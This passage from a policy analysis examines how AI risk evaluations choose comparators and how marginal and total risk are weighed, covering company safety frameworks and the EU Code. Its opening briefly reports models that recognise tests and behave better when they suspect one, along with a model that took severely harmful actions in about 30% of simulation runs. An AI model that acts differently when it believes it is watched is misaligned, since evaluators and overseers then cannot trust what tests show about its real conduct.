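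If the comparator is Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is 4 points worse and Opus 4.7 is 3 points better. A developer with several lines of models therefore has some choice over which one counts as the previous model, and it should choose before testing. AISI runs the older models alongside the newer ones, which also avoids mistaking a change in the tests for a change in the models. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* covered Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an unreleased version of Opus 4.5, and AISI has since expanded the tests. Models in the earlier rounds often refused to help with safety research, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never did, but some of that change could come from the new tests.

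Comparisons of behaviour can also mislead because a new model may be better than the old one at recognising tests, and so behave better in tests without behaving better elsewhere. AISI found that all four models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimates that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that influence what it did in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Nobody outside the company can tell from these figures how much better or worse Mythos 5.2 would have behaved had it not suspected a test, so any apparent improvement on Mythos 5.1 is hard to interpret.

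Even an accurate comparison with the previous model doesn't show the total risk. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% for its predecessor. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still a lot. Risk can also rise and still be low. In April 2026 Anthropic described the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Stating both the total risk and the change, as Anthropic did there, prevents readers from mistaking one for the other.

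*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template for accepting an update largely because it does no worse than its predecessor. The developer shows "no statistically significant degradation" on safety tests and provides evidence about monitoring and control of updates. This wording is risky because a small enough test will miss almost any degradation. It would be better to ask the developer to rule out a degradation larger than a stated amount.

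An outside evaluator can continue a series of comparisons only if the developer provides the next model. Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time it had done so with one of its models, according to Kelly (2026), *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

### The best rival or open-weight model

A comparison with the best available alternative estimates how much risk one release adds, given what people can already get. If graduates can already download a free model that gives them a 9% chance of success, publishing M adds zero percentage points to that chance. M is no safer as a result, but withholding it would not stop them. This comparison suits a company that controls only its own model, although writers disagree about whether added risk should decide whether a model is released.

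Biologists sometimes reason this way too. Williams and colleagues note that when several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the risk of one more laboratory fairly low, whereas work with a new pathogen would add a new danger. They add that such laboratories face much stricter oversight than AI companies. By contrast, they find it hard to imagine an aviation regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers.

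The best rival model is the one most useful to someone who wants to do harm. A weaker model that never refuses may be more useful to an attacker than the most capable one, which may refuse dangerous requests. The organisers should give participants the same tools, practice and time with the rival as with M, and remove the rival's refusals if an attacker could. Otherwise the study will underestimate the rival, which makes M look more dangerous by comparison.

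Errors in the other direction seem more likely when the company testing M also chooses the comparator. Williams and colleagues explain that a company may have to rely on its rival's announcements, which can exaggerate what a model can do. The company also may not see all the rival's safeguards, since firms keep some confidential. Overestimating the rival's abilities and underestimating its safeguards both make the company's own model look harmless. This matters more because several companies have written comparisons with competitors into their safety policies.

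An open-weight model is a more reliable comparator than a rival's online service. Anyone can run it and check the result, and its developer can't take back downloaded copies. A rival can change or withdraw its online model the day after the trial, removing the alternative on which the company based its decision.

### A human expert or tutor

The comparator can also be a human expert. If the expert does the task in place of the model, the comparison shows whether the model matches human skill. If the expert tutors novices for as many hours as other novices spend with the model, it shows whether the model can replace a teacher. The tutoring design closely resembles one that Freedland and colleagues list for medicine, in which patients receive the same intervention from a human or a computer.

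These comparisons suit decisions about scarce skills. If only a few hundred people know how to do something dangerous, a government will want to know whether a model can replace their expertise. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 uses this kind of comparator. One of the company's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons is whether a model could functionally replace "rare expert talent", which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could not. For AI research, it compared the model with its own researchers and engineers and found the model well below them.

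Experts differ, so the result of a comparison with only one depends mostly on who was chosen. A fair trial would use several experts and give them the same equipment and time limits as the model. Estimates of how long a person would need, like AISI's 20 hours for the network attack, are easier to get and give a useful sense of scale, but timing several experts would give firmer evidence.

The result can also seem more reassuring than it is. Suppose a patient virologist could raise the graduates' success rate to 30%. The rate with M, 9%, would be 21 points lower than with the virologist but still 4 points higher than with internet search. Most people who want to build a weapon can't find a virologist willing to teach them, but all of them can use a published model at any hour. "Well below expert level" therefore describes only the model's skill, and someone worried about attacks also needs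 to know how many people would gain access to it.

### The existing human process

When an organisation wants AI to take over part of its work, the obvious comparator is how people do that work now. The comparison estimates the benefit or harm of switching to AI. It suits hospitals, banks and government offices better than a developer worried that its AI could help attackers with weapons, because there is no established human process for giving that help to compare with.

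European transport regulators have a principle for replacing one system with another, called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"). Williams and colleagues describe it as requiring that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. For example, a railway replacing its signalling would have to show that passengers will be at least as safe as under the old signalling.

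GAMAB fits AI best when the AI replaces an existing system. New railway signalling replaces the old, so passengers face the risk of only one system at a time. When a company releases an AI model, older models and search engines usually remain in use, and people may combine them. A model that is no more dangerous than its predecessor can therefore still add to the total risk if both are available. GAMAB also assumes that the existing system is safe enough to serve as the standard. Railways have long accident records to support that assumption, but many human processes have never been seriously tested.

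Lee and colleagues describe such a process in a case study of government tenders. Two officials normally score each supplier's bid separately and then settle their differences. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one official, working from the bid and the scoring rules. The researchers prepared 200 synthetic tenders and gave them to pairs of humans and to pairs of one human and the AI. Nobody knows the correct score for a tender, so they measured how often the two members of a pair were inconsistent. The rate was 3.0% for two humans and 2.8% for a human and the AI. They concluded that the office could safely adopt the system.

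The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, and an AI with the same biases as the human reviewer would score very well on consistency. A difference of 0.2 points is also less than half a tender in 200. If each pair's rate comes from 200 separate yes-or-no judgements, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3.5 points better to 3 points worse, so the data are compatible with an AI that doubles the rate of inconsistency.

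The researchers had also set an acceptance threshold of 5%. In a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new option is at most a stated margin worse than the old one, the threshold applies to the difference between the two processes. Lee and colleagues instead applied it to the AI pair's full inconsistency rate of 2.8%. The difference would probably have passed as well, but a margin of 5 points would let inconsistency rise from 3% to 8%, which seems generous. The comparator was still sensible, because the office had two human reviewers and was deciding whether to replace one of them.

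### When the comparator is a level of exposure

Once an AI system is everywhere, researchers have to compare different amounts of exposure, and the five approaches that Morgan and colleagues illustrated with noise carry over fairly easily. For the effect of chatbots on, say, teenagers' sleep, they would be:

- each additional hour of use per week
- the heaviest users in the available studies against the lightest
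- teenagers in one country against those in another, or against a global average
- use above a known harmful level against use below it
- present use against the level that a feasible measure, such as a nightly limit, could achieve.

Morgan and colleagues consider none of the five superior in general, but they suggest starting with the first, because reviewers can't choose a sensible cut-off until they know the shape of the relationship. For most effects of AI, that shape is probably still unknown. If reviewers intend to let the data determine the groups, as with heaviest and lightest users, they should say so beforehand in a protocol. Comparisons between countries need particular care, because reviewers have to account for everything else that differs between the populations. Morgan and colleagues give the example of comparing air pollution in China with the global average. Countries with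 heavy chatbot use also differ from others in ways such as income and schooling.

### Matching the comparator to the decision

Freedland and colleagues observe that arguments about comparators are often really about what a trial is for. A reviewer who dislikes the comparator may persuade the researchers to change it, leaving them with a trial that can't answer their original question. *Purpose-guided trial design in health-related behavioral intervention research* describes how to prevent this when planning a trial, by checking the design and the comparator against the trial's main purpose. The panel's procedure also starts with the purpose. Researchers choose the ideal comparator for it before considering cost, ethics and other obstacles. If they can't overcome an obstacle, they should reconsider the purpose as well as the comparator.

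The company with the unpublished weights wants to know what publishing them would add to what graduates can already obtain. Its comparator is therefore regular use of the best model that anyone can download, with refusals removed and the same web search and 20 hours of practice. A government considering a law on all open-weight models would need a different comparator for the same graduates.

Some decisions need more than one comparator, and each comparison should then have its own certainty rating. In the anticoagulant example from Schünemann and colleagues, a panel might have high-quality evidence for one drug and low-quality evidence for another.

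| Decision | Comparator | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model needs a larger trial | No tool at all | Everything a person gains from the model |
| Whether to regulate a class of AI models | Internet search without AI | What AI adds to ordinary research |
| Whether risk has grown over several releases | The tools of a fixed past year | The accumulated change since that year |
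| Whether the old safeguards are enough for an update | The developer's previous model | The change from one version to the next |
| Whether to publish a model's weights | The best model people can already download | What publication adds to the world as it is |
| Whether a model has removed a shortage of skill | A human expert or tutor | How far the model can replace expertise |
| Whether AI should take over a task at work | The existing human process | The effect of the switch |
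| Whether to limit a system already in wide use | Present use of the system | What the limit could achieve |

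## Whether added risk or total risk should decide

The company that owns M compares it with the best model people can already download to see how much risk publishing M would add. A government might ask how high the total risk has become, regardless of who raised it. The same model can therefore look acceptable to the company and unacceptable to the government. Writers on AI policy have argued for years about whether added risk or total risk should decide a release, mostly under the name "marginal risk".

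### How marginal risk entered AI policy

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) did much to bring the term "marginal risk" into the debate. The paper defined it as the extent to which open-weight models raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that posed by closed models or older technology such as web search. Open-weight models then included the language model Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

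An open model's added risk can depend on whether it is compared with web search or with a closed model. A model that accurately describes a dangerous virus adds little risk over web search if the same facts are on Wikipedia. It may add more over a closed model, whose developer can block the request or close the user's account. But Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed models are safe, since their safeguards can fail too.

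Their framework for assessing a kind of misuse has six steps. They tried it on two examples, the use of AI to find flaws in software and its use to make sexual images of real people without consent:

| Step | Finding software flaws | Faking sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know or public figures |
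| Describe the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools for finding flaws | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping, and one bot made over 100,000 images |
| Describe existing defences | Companies patch flaws and pay outsiders to report them | Online platforms take images down |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Non-experts can now make images of a specific person, and have done so |
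| Ask how easily society could defend itself | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | The models run on a phone, so only distribution is easy to target |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep the better tools | Models already released will stay in use |

They judged the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images, so a single verdict on open models would have been wrong about one of them.

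Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven published studies, each on a different common worry: scam emails tailored to the victim, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven analyses were incomplete, and four, including those on biological weapons and cyberattacks, gave no evidence of marginal risk.

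Kapoor and colleagues said only that the six studies did not, on their own, show an increase in risk, which is not a finding of safety. A GRADE table would show the missing evidence as an empty row, not as zero added risk. They also said that their framework couldn't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the risks of openness against the benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

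### The American government's version

NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, used the idea in its 2024 report on models with widely available weights. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater than that from similar models with closed weights, greater than that from less capable AI and other technology such as search engines, and came from future releases, in addition to any risk from weights already public.

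Under this definition, a danger that open and closed models share equally doesn't count, however large it is. NTIA wanted to avoid restricting open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It limited the definition to future releases because nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. But it added that the existence of other unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

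Most of the organisations that commented on the plan liked this approach. Several, including Meta and GitHub, publish or host open models and so had an interest in a test that few models would fail. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which doesn't sell AI, also thought it important to consider what open models add to older technology.

The definition proved hard to apply. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a chapter of the same report, describes putting a number on marginal risk as "extremely difficult" even for someone who could predict future models' performance exactly. NTIA therefore recommended that the government monitor the field, partly by watching closed models, since open ones would probably match them within months or years. It also noted that under any monitoring plan, the evidence for restricting a model may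 arrive only after its release, because researchers mostly study models that are already public.

### What has changed since 2024

The 2024 findings are more out of date than the methods. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Zhang and colleagues have since found that access to models more than tripled novices' accuracy on digital biology tasks. The low rating for software flaws depended on the assumption that defenders would keep the better tools and that better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. That assumption looks less secure now that Mythos Preview has taken over AISI's simulated network, although nobody was defending the network.

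Mythos Preview is a closed model, but open models follow quickly. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind those of the best closed models (reported in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). In 2024, most organisations that gave NTIA an estimate of the general gap put it at six to eighteen months. Closed models seem to provide the early warning that NTIA hoped for, though only a short one.

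Evidence has also arrived too late at least once, if Anthropic is right about the Chinese model GLM-5.3. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Z.ai released the model's weights in August, and Anthropic argued in late September that the model posed a major cyberattack risk. By then anyone could have downloaded it. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so an independent assessment would be useful.

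### How small increases add up

"Marginal risk" has meant two different quantities from the start, because it can be measured against a pre-AI comparator, such as web search, or a post-AI one, such as a current closed model. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, argue that developers should always specify which they mean. Unlike a pre-AI comparator, which stays fixed, a post-AI comparator rises whenever somebody releases a more dangerous model. Alaga and Chen worry that if developers shift to post-AI comparators, each new model could look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

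Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1% before any of these models exist, and each release raises it by a tenth of its current level. After *n* releases,

total risk = 1% × 1.1ⁿ

| Release | Total risk | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 0.10 points | 0.10 points |
| 5 | 1.61% | 0.15 points | 0.61 points |
| 10 | 2.59% | 0.24 points | 1.59 points |

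If each release raises the risk by 10%, the risk is about 2.6 times as high after ten releases and nearly 11 times as high after 25, although every developer can truthfully report an increase of only 10%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns of this exponential growth and objects most strongly to developers who justify each open-weight release by comparing it with their last one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, calls the problem "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

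A partial remedy is to set the limit in percentage points instead of as a relative increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk this way because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If each release may add at most 0.1 points, ten releases can still raise the risk from 1% to 2%, though a 10% relative limit would let it reach 2.6%. Limits per release also encourage companies to split a large increase across several releases. A company that may not raise the risk by 21% at once can release two models that raise it by 10% each.

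Small steps are also very hard to detect. Suppose 8% of biology graduates complete a test task with the previous model and 8.8% with the new one. By the usual standards, a trial would need about 19,000 people per group to detect the difference. After ten steps of the same proportion, the success rate would be almost 21%, and a trial comparing the newest model with the original would need only about 115 people per group. Ten companies could therefore each run a respectable trial and honestly report no significant increase, even though their models together had more than doubled the success rate.

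The calculation assumes that defences stay the same, but they may change. If better software patches, vaccines and screening cut the risk by 5% after every release, the risk after ten releases is about 1.6 times its starting level. If they cut it by 10%, it ends up about a tenth below that level. The arithmetic therefore shows only that total risk could rise a long way while every comparison with the previous model looked harmless. Whether it is rising depends partly on defences, which Kapoor and colleagues cover in two of their six steps.

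### Does marginal risk excuse recklessness?

Some critics reject judging AI systems by added risk as an excuse for building dangerous ones. They compare AI companies to a careless virus laboratory that has, say, a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. In their view, the laboratory's conduct doesn't become acceptable because its director discovers that another laboratory is just as careless.

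The example is persuasive, but the laboratory's risk would also be unacceptable if measured as marginal risk. If accidents at the two laboratories are independent, the chance that at least one starts a pandemic is 1.99% a month. Closing one would cut that by 0.99 percentage points, almost its full 1% risk. When the danger is accidents, each careless party adds nearly all of its own risk to the total. The excuse that others already pose the same risk is valid only where one source of harm can replace another, for instance where an attacker needs just one model and already has one. Williams and colleagues doubt that rival models are that interchangeable.

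The critics also argue that because only about three to ten companies build the most advanced models, each should account for roughly a tenth to a third of the total risk. If the total is an intolerable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably intolerable too.

Defenders of marginal risk reply that the total doesn't divide so evenly. Imagine three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. Whoever builds it first has a 10% chance of making it safe, and a safe one prevents any later disaster. The chance of catastrophe is

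three developers: (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.3%

two developers: (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.4%

The third developer adds 2.9 percentage points, whereas an even split would assign it about 30. The critics' arithmetic is nearly right when risks are small and independent. Three independent 1% risks combine to 2.97%, and removing one lowers the total by 0.98 points. The arithmetic overstates each developer's contribution when the risks are large, or when developers share the same flawed methods and so tend to fail together.

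However, the corrected arithmetic may support the critics' case better than their own arithmetic does. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that its withdrawal would lower the risk by only 2.9 points. Those contributions sum to less than 9 points out of 89, so this way of counting leaves nobody responsible for about 80 points, even though the three developers together create the whole risk.

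Courts have dealt with similar cases. Williams and colleagues imagine someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company could argue that its precautions would have changed nothing, because exposure at the other four mines would still have caused the cancer. Some jurisdictions would hold every company liable anyway.

The excuse can also become self-fulfilling. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the possibility that companies will include their competitors' expected future models in the comparator. Each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to do so.

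### The best case for each side

A developer controls only the risk it adds. If people can already download a model as dangerous as M and just as easy to use, withholding M denies everyone its benefits and prevents very little harm. A rule based on total risk can also produce absurd results. If a regulator limits the risk of some catastrophe to 0.5% a year and the risk is already 1%, every new model would fail, even a translation tool that adds no risk. The Frontier Model Forum adds that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a developer that had to meet a fixed historical standard could be held responsible for changes it didn't cause.

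Added risk is also usually easier to measure. Williams and colleagues point out that the total probability of a catastrophe is very hard to estimate, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. Researchers can often compare two systems without knowing that probability. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about AI in the workplace, which is that when nobody can establish the right answers, an organisation can at least compare the AI with the process it would replace.

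On the other side, society bears the total risk. Residents of a city face the combined danger from every model an attacker could use, no matter which company added the last tenth of a point. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how older industries set limits on risk without subtracting a baseline. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable.

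However, each of these limits applies to a single aircraft or plant, and investigators can usually work out which one failed. An attacker might use three AI models and a search engine, and nobody could say how much each contributed to the attack. So regulators can't simply copy the aviation rule for misuse of AI, although it might suit accidents traceable to a single system.

If a danger did not exist before AI, the risk that AI adds is the total risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models and then the amount they add, but it notes that loss of control over AI has no such baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* accordingly prefers added risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for new ones, such as rogue AI. If the comparator already includes AI, added and total risk differ again, because a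 second dangerous system can still seem to add little risk compared with the first.

### Whether reporting both figures settles it

One compromise is to publish both the added risk and the total risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this for cybercrime. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime would cost the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and separately calculates the harm that AI adds. If a model added 1%, that would be $5 billion at the central estimate and between $1 billion and $10 billion across the interval. Readers given only the 1% may not realise how much money is at stake, while the $505 billion total alone may lead them to blame the model for crimes it had nothing to do with.

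Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a qualitative version. The company, which publishes open-weight models, considers both whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, and it favours releasing models in stages while defences improve.

Even with both figures, people can still disagree about who has to act. The developer of the tenth release in the table reports a total risk of 2.59%, up 0.24 points since the ninth release and 1.59 points since the start. A regulator accepts these numbers but says that 2.59% is too high and somebody has to stop. The developer says that cancelling the release would lower the risk by only 0.24 points. If the nine earlier models have open weights, nobody can withdraw them. Publishing both figures is still worthwhile, because a regulator who had seen only "a 10% increase" might never have objected.

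Alaga and Chen recommend that developers also share more about the factors behind the risk and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. But no developer controls the combined risk alone. A government could set a ceiling on the total and divide the remaining room among developers, as some governments do with pollution permits. It would first need a decent estimate of the total. Anterola and colleagues call their own cyber parameters illustrative and found the evidence on biological risk too thin to support any numerical limit. Ziosi and colleagues still list measuring the risk that builds up across the industry as an open problem.

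GRADE requires a comparator suited to the decision but doesn't prescribe added or total risk, and different people face different decisions. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentions reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The comparator for that decision is whatever those companies would use instead, and the comparison would reveal very little about a foreign attacker who already has a copy. Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights and that protectionist bans wouldn't address his most serious security concerns.

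A panel that needs both figures can write two PICO questions and rate the certainty of each answer. The answer about added risk will often get the higher rating, but it would be a mistake to let added risk decide for that reason. Schünemann and colleagues warned about the same mistake with outcomes.

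## Comparators written into company safety policies and law

Most companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on how dangerous a model may become before they must act, so they have had to take a position on added and total risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve such policies, nine of which set capability thresholds. When a model reaches a threshold, the company promises stronger safeguards or a halt. Most thresholds can be read as yes-or-no PICO questions, although the comparator may be missing or given only in a phrase or footnote.

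### OpenAI: 2021 for biology, 2024 for research

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model counts as High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. In PICO form:

- **Population:** anyone with a basic relevant technical background
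- **Intervention:** the model, which OpenAI tests with almost no refusals and the best supporting software available
- **Comparator:** unlimited access to the tools available in 2021
- **Outcome:** creating a known biological or chemical threat

OpenAI doesn't quantify "meaningful", so two people could agree on the size of the effect but disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. The comparator is also slightly ambiguous, because OpenAI was already selling access to its language model GPT-3 in 2021. OpenAI probably means a pre-AI comparator, since elsewhere in the framework it tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same outcome with tools like those of 2021 and without advanced AI.

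For AI research, OpenAI's comparator is 2024. A model is rated High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to the same researchers in 2024. One way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. These are before-and-after comparisons, so OpenAI would have to separate the model's effect from that of any staff or computing power added since 2024.

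Some thresholds have no comparator. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Evaluators can test for that ability directly, but that test doesn't measure how much the model would add to what attackers can already do.

Rivals' models matter at the next stage, when OpenAI decides which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Its internal Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. Section 4.3, headed "Marginal risk", goes further. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements, on three conditions:

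- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Suppose 5% of biology graduates complete a dangerous task with the tools available in 2021 and 9% do so with M, the model from the earlier examples. M adds 4 percentage points over the 2021 tools however many similar models other companies release, so it keeps its High rating. But if a rival released a model with the same 9% success rate and no safeguards, that could give OpenAI grounds to weaken M's safeguards.

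The first condition has its own unstated comparator. The rival's release has already raised the overall risk, and weaker safeguards on M may add very little to that higher level. But the combined increase over the level before the rival's release could be large.

### Anthropic: the models of 2023

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The population is a well-funded team, for example one with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

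The comparator therefore combines a human expert with a fixed year. The year matters because the best models of 2023 included GPT-4. Any help GPT-4 could already give such a team doesn't count towards the threshold, but it would under a 2021 comparator.

Anthropic's threshold for known types of weapon doesn't specify a comparator. The test is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. The Frontier Model Forum described an earlier version of Anthropic's policy as using a fixed 2023 comparator for initial risk assessments, before safeguards. Version 3.4 mentions 2023 models only in the footnote on novel weapons.

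Anthropic would consider its threshold for AI research met if AI progress doubled and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. The doubling has to be relative to both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Models that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

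The July revision dealt with a case in which progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools bring it back to the old pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without the tools, but no faster than it was in the past. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to detect runaway acceleration and a steady pace may continue. By this rule, AI could be responsible for half of all progress in the field without triggering the stronger measures.

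Anthropic also promises to acknowledge, in the Risk Report it publishes every three to six months, when its models pose significant total risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it finds the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how that comparison influenced the decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation.

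The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve these reports. If marginal-risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. This makes it harder to rely on the argument without their knowledge, though Anthropic doesn't define "major".

### What Anthropic means by marginal risk

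In Kapoor and colleagues' academic definition, marginal risk is a difference between two levels of risk, and the comparator can be web search or a closed model.

Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as "arguing that the risks imposed by our systems in particular are relatively lower" in view of the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Unlike the academic definition, this one considers only other AI systems, so a comparison with web search doesn't count. It also describes an argument that the company's own risk is relatively low, whereas Kapoor and colleagues describe a quantity to be estimated.

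Suppose again that graduates succeed 5% of the time with web search and 9% with M, and that they also succeed 9% of the time with a rival's model. M then adds 4 percentage points over web search and none over the rival's model. Kapoor and colleagues would accept either comparison as marginal risk, but only the second resembles Anthropic's marginal risk analysis. A company could therefore report low marginal risk and an academic high marginal risk from the same data.

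Anthropic's definition is meant only to identify the kind of argument that needs extra approval. It does that reasonably well, since a board should want to check the argument that "our rivals are just as dangerous". The word "unavoidably" is more doubtful, because it fits open weights that people have already downloaded but not online models, which a rival or a regulator could still withdraw.

### Other companies and the European code

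Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research nonprofit, found that at least six of them referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. The table combines their findings with the wording METR collected. It gives the date of each version because companies revise these documents often. Anthropic, for example, revised its policy four times in the five months after a major rewrite in February 2026.

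| Policy | Comparator for judging a model | How rivals' models can matter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools of 2021 for biology, 2024 for AI research | Safeguards may change if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Best AI models of 2023 for novel weapons, past and expected progress for AI research | May help justify going ahead, with extra approval if they play a major role |
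| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No generative AI, for biological and similar weapons | Security may be lower if similar public models have weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | The world without this particular model | The model isn't "critical" if the harm could happen without it |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Currently available tools and information | The comparator includes open-weight models |
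| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | "Existing tools" might include rivals' models |
| EU Code of Practice | None in its measure on risk tiers | Apparently allowed for security against open models, unclear for safety |

The same model could get very different results under these policies. If graduates have a 5% chance of success with the tools of 2021 and a 9% chance with either M or a free open-weight model, M adds 4 points over the 2021 tools, but the marginal uplift that Microsoft considers would be zero. Microsoft also weighs other factors, so a zero wouldn't necessarily settle its decision.

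Meta's critical threshold is the hardest to reach. A model meets it only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Once two companies have models that could each make an attack possible, neither model is essential, so neither meets the definition. The first such model to be released might meet it, but an equally dangerous model from a second company would not. Meta's lower thresholds could still apply, because they depend on how much uplift a model gives.

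The EU Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, as quoted by METR, companies define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The measure doesn't specify a comparator, so a company could apparently define its tiers relative to the tools available in 2021 or to last month's best open model.

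The Code treats security, such as protecting weights from theft, separately from safety, such as stopping a model from helping attackers. According to Williams and colleagues, Commitment 6, which covers security, appears to permit comparisons with open models. This makes some sense, because a thief gains little from stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether a company may use the same reasoning for safety.

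### Why companies want the option

Anthropic argues that if one company stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. OpenAI makes the narrower point that its own safeguards can achieve less when a rival's model lacks them. Google DeepMind likewise says some of its security measures have limited social value unless the whole field adopts them.

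Cost is probably a reason too, although Williams and colleagues found no company that gave it as one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI introduced new monitoring in 2026 that adds about 20% to the computing it uses. A rival without such monitoring could use that computing for training.

The Frontier Model Forum says a comparator fixed at a past date is clear and consistent, but could put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. It also says a comparator that follows the market could lead to the "risk creep" described earlier.

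The Forum suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the rest of the industry currently is, and share enough about their safeguards to let others check. Sharing information would help, but a promise tied to the industry's current standard would allow everyone's safeguards to weaken together, so it doesn't solve risk creep.

### GovAI's objections

A company that wants to weaken its safeguards because a rival's are weak has to establish three things, and Williams and colleagues consider each difficult.

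A company would struggle to establish that a rival's model has crossed the threshold, since companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them, and it has much less information about a rival's model.

Whether a rival's safeguards are weaker can be hard to judge, because some safeguards are confidential and two companies may achieve similar protection by different methods. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work.

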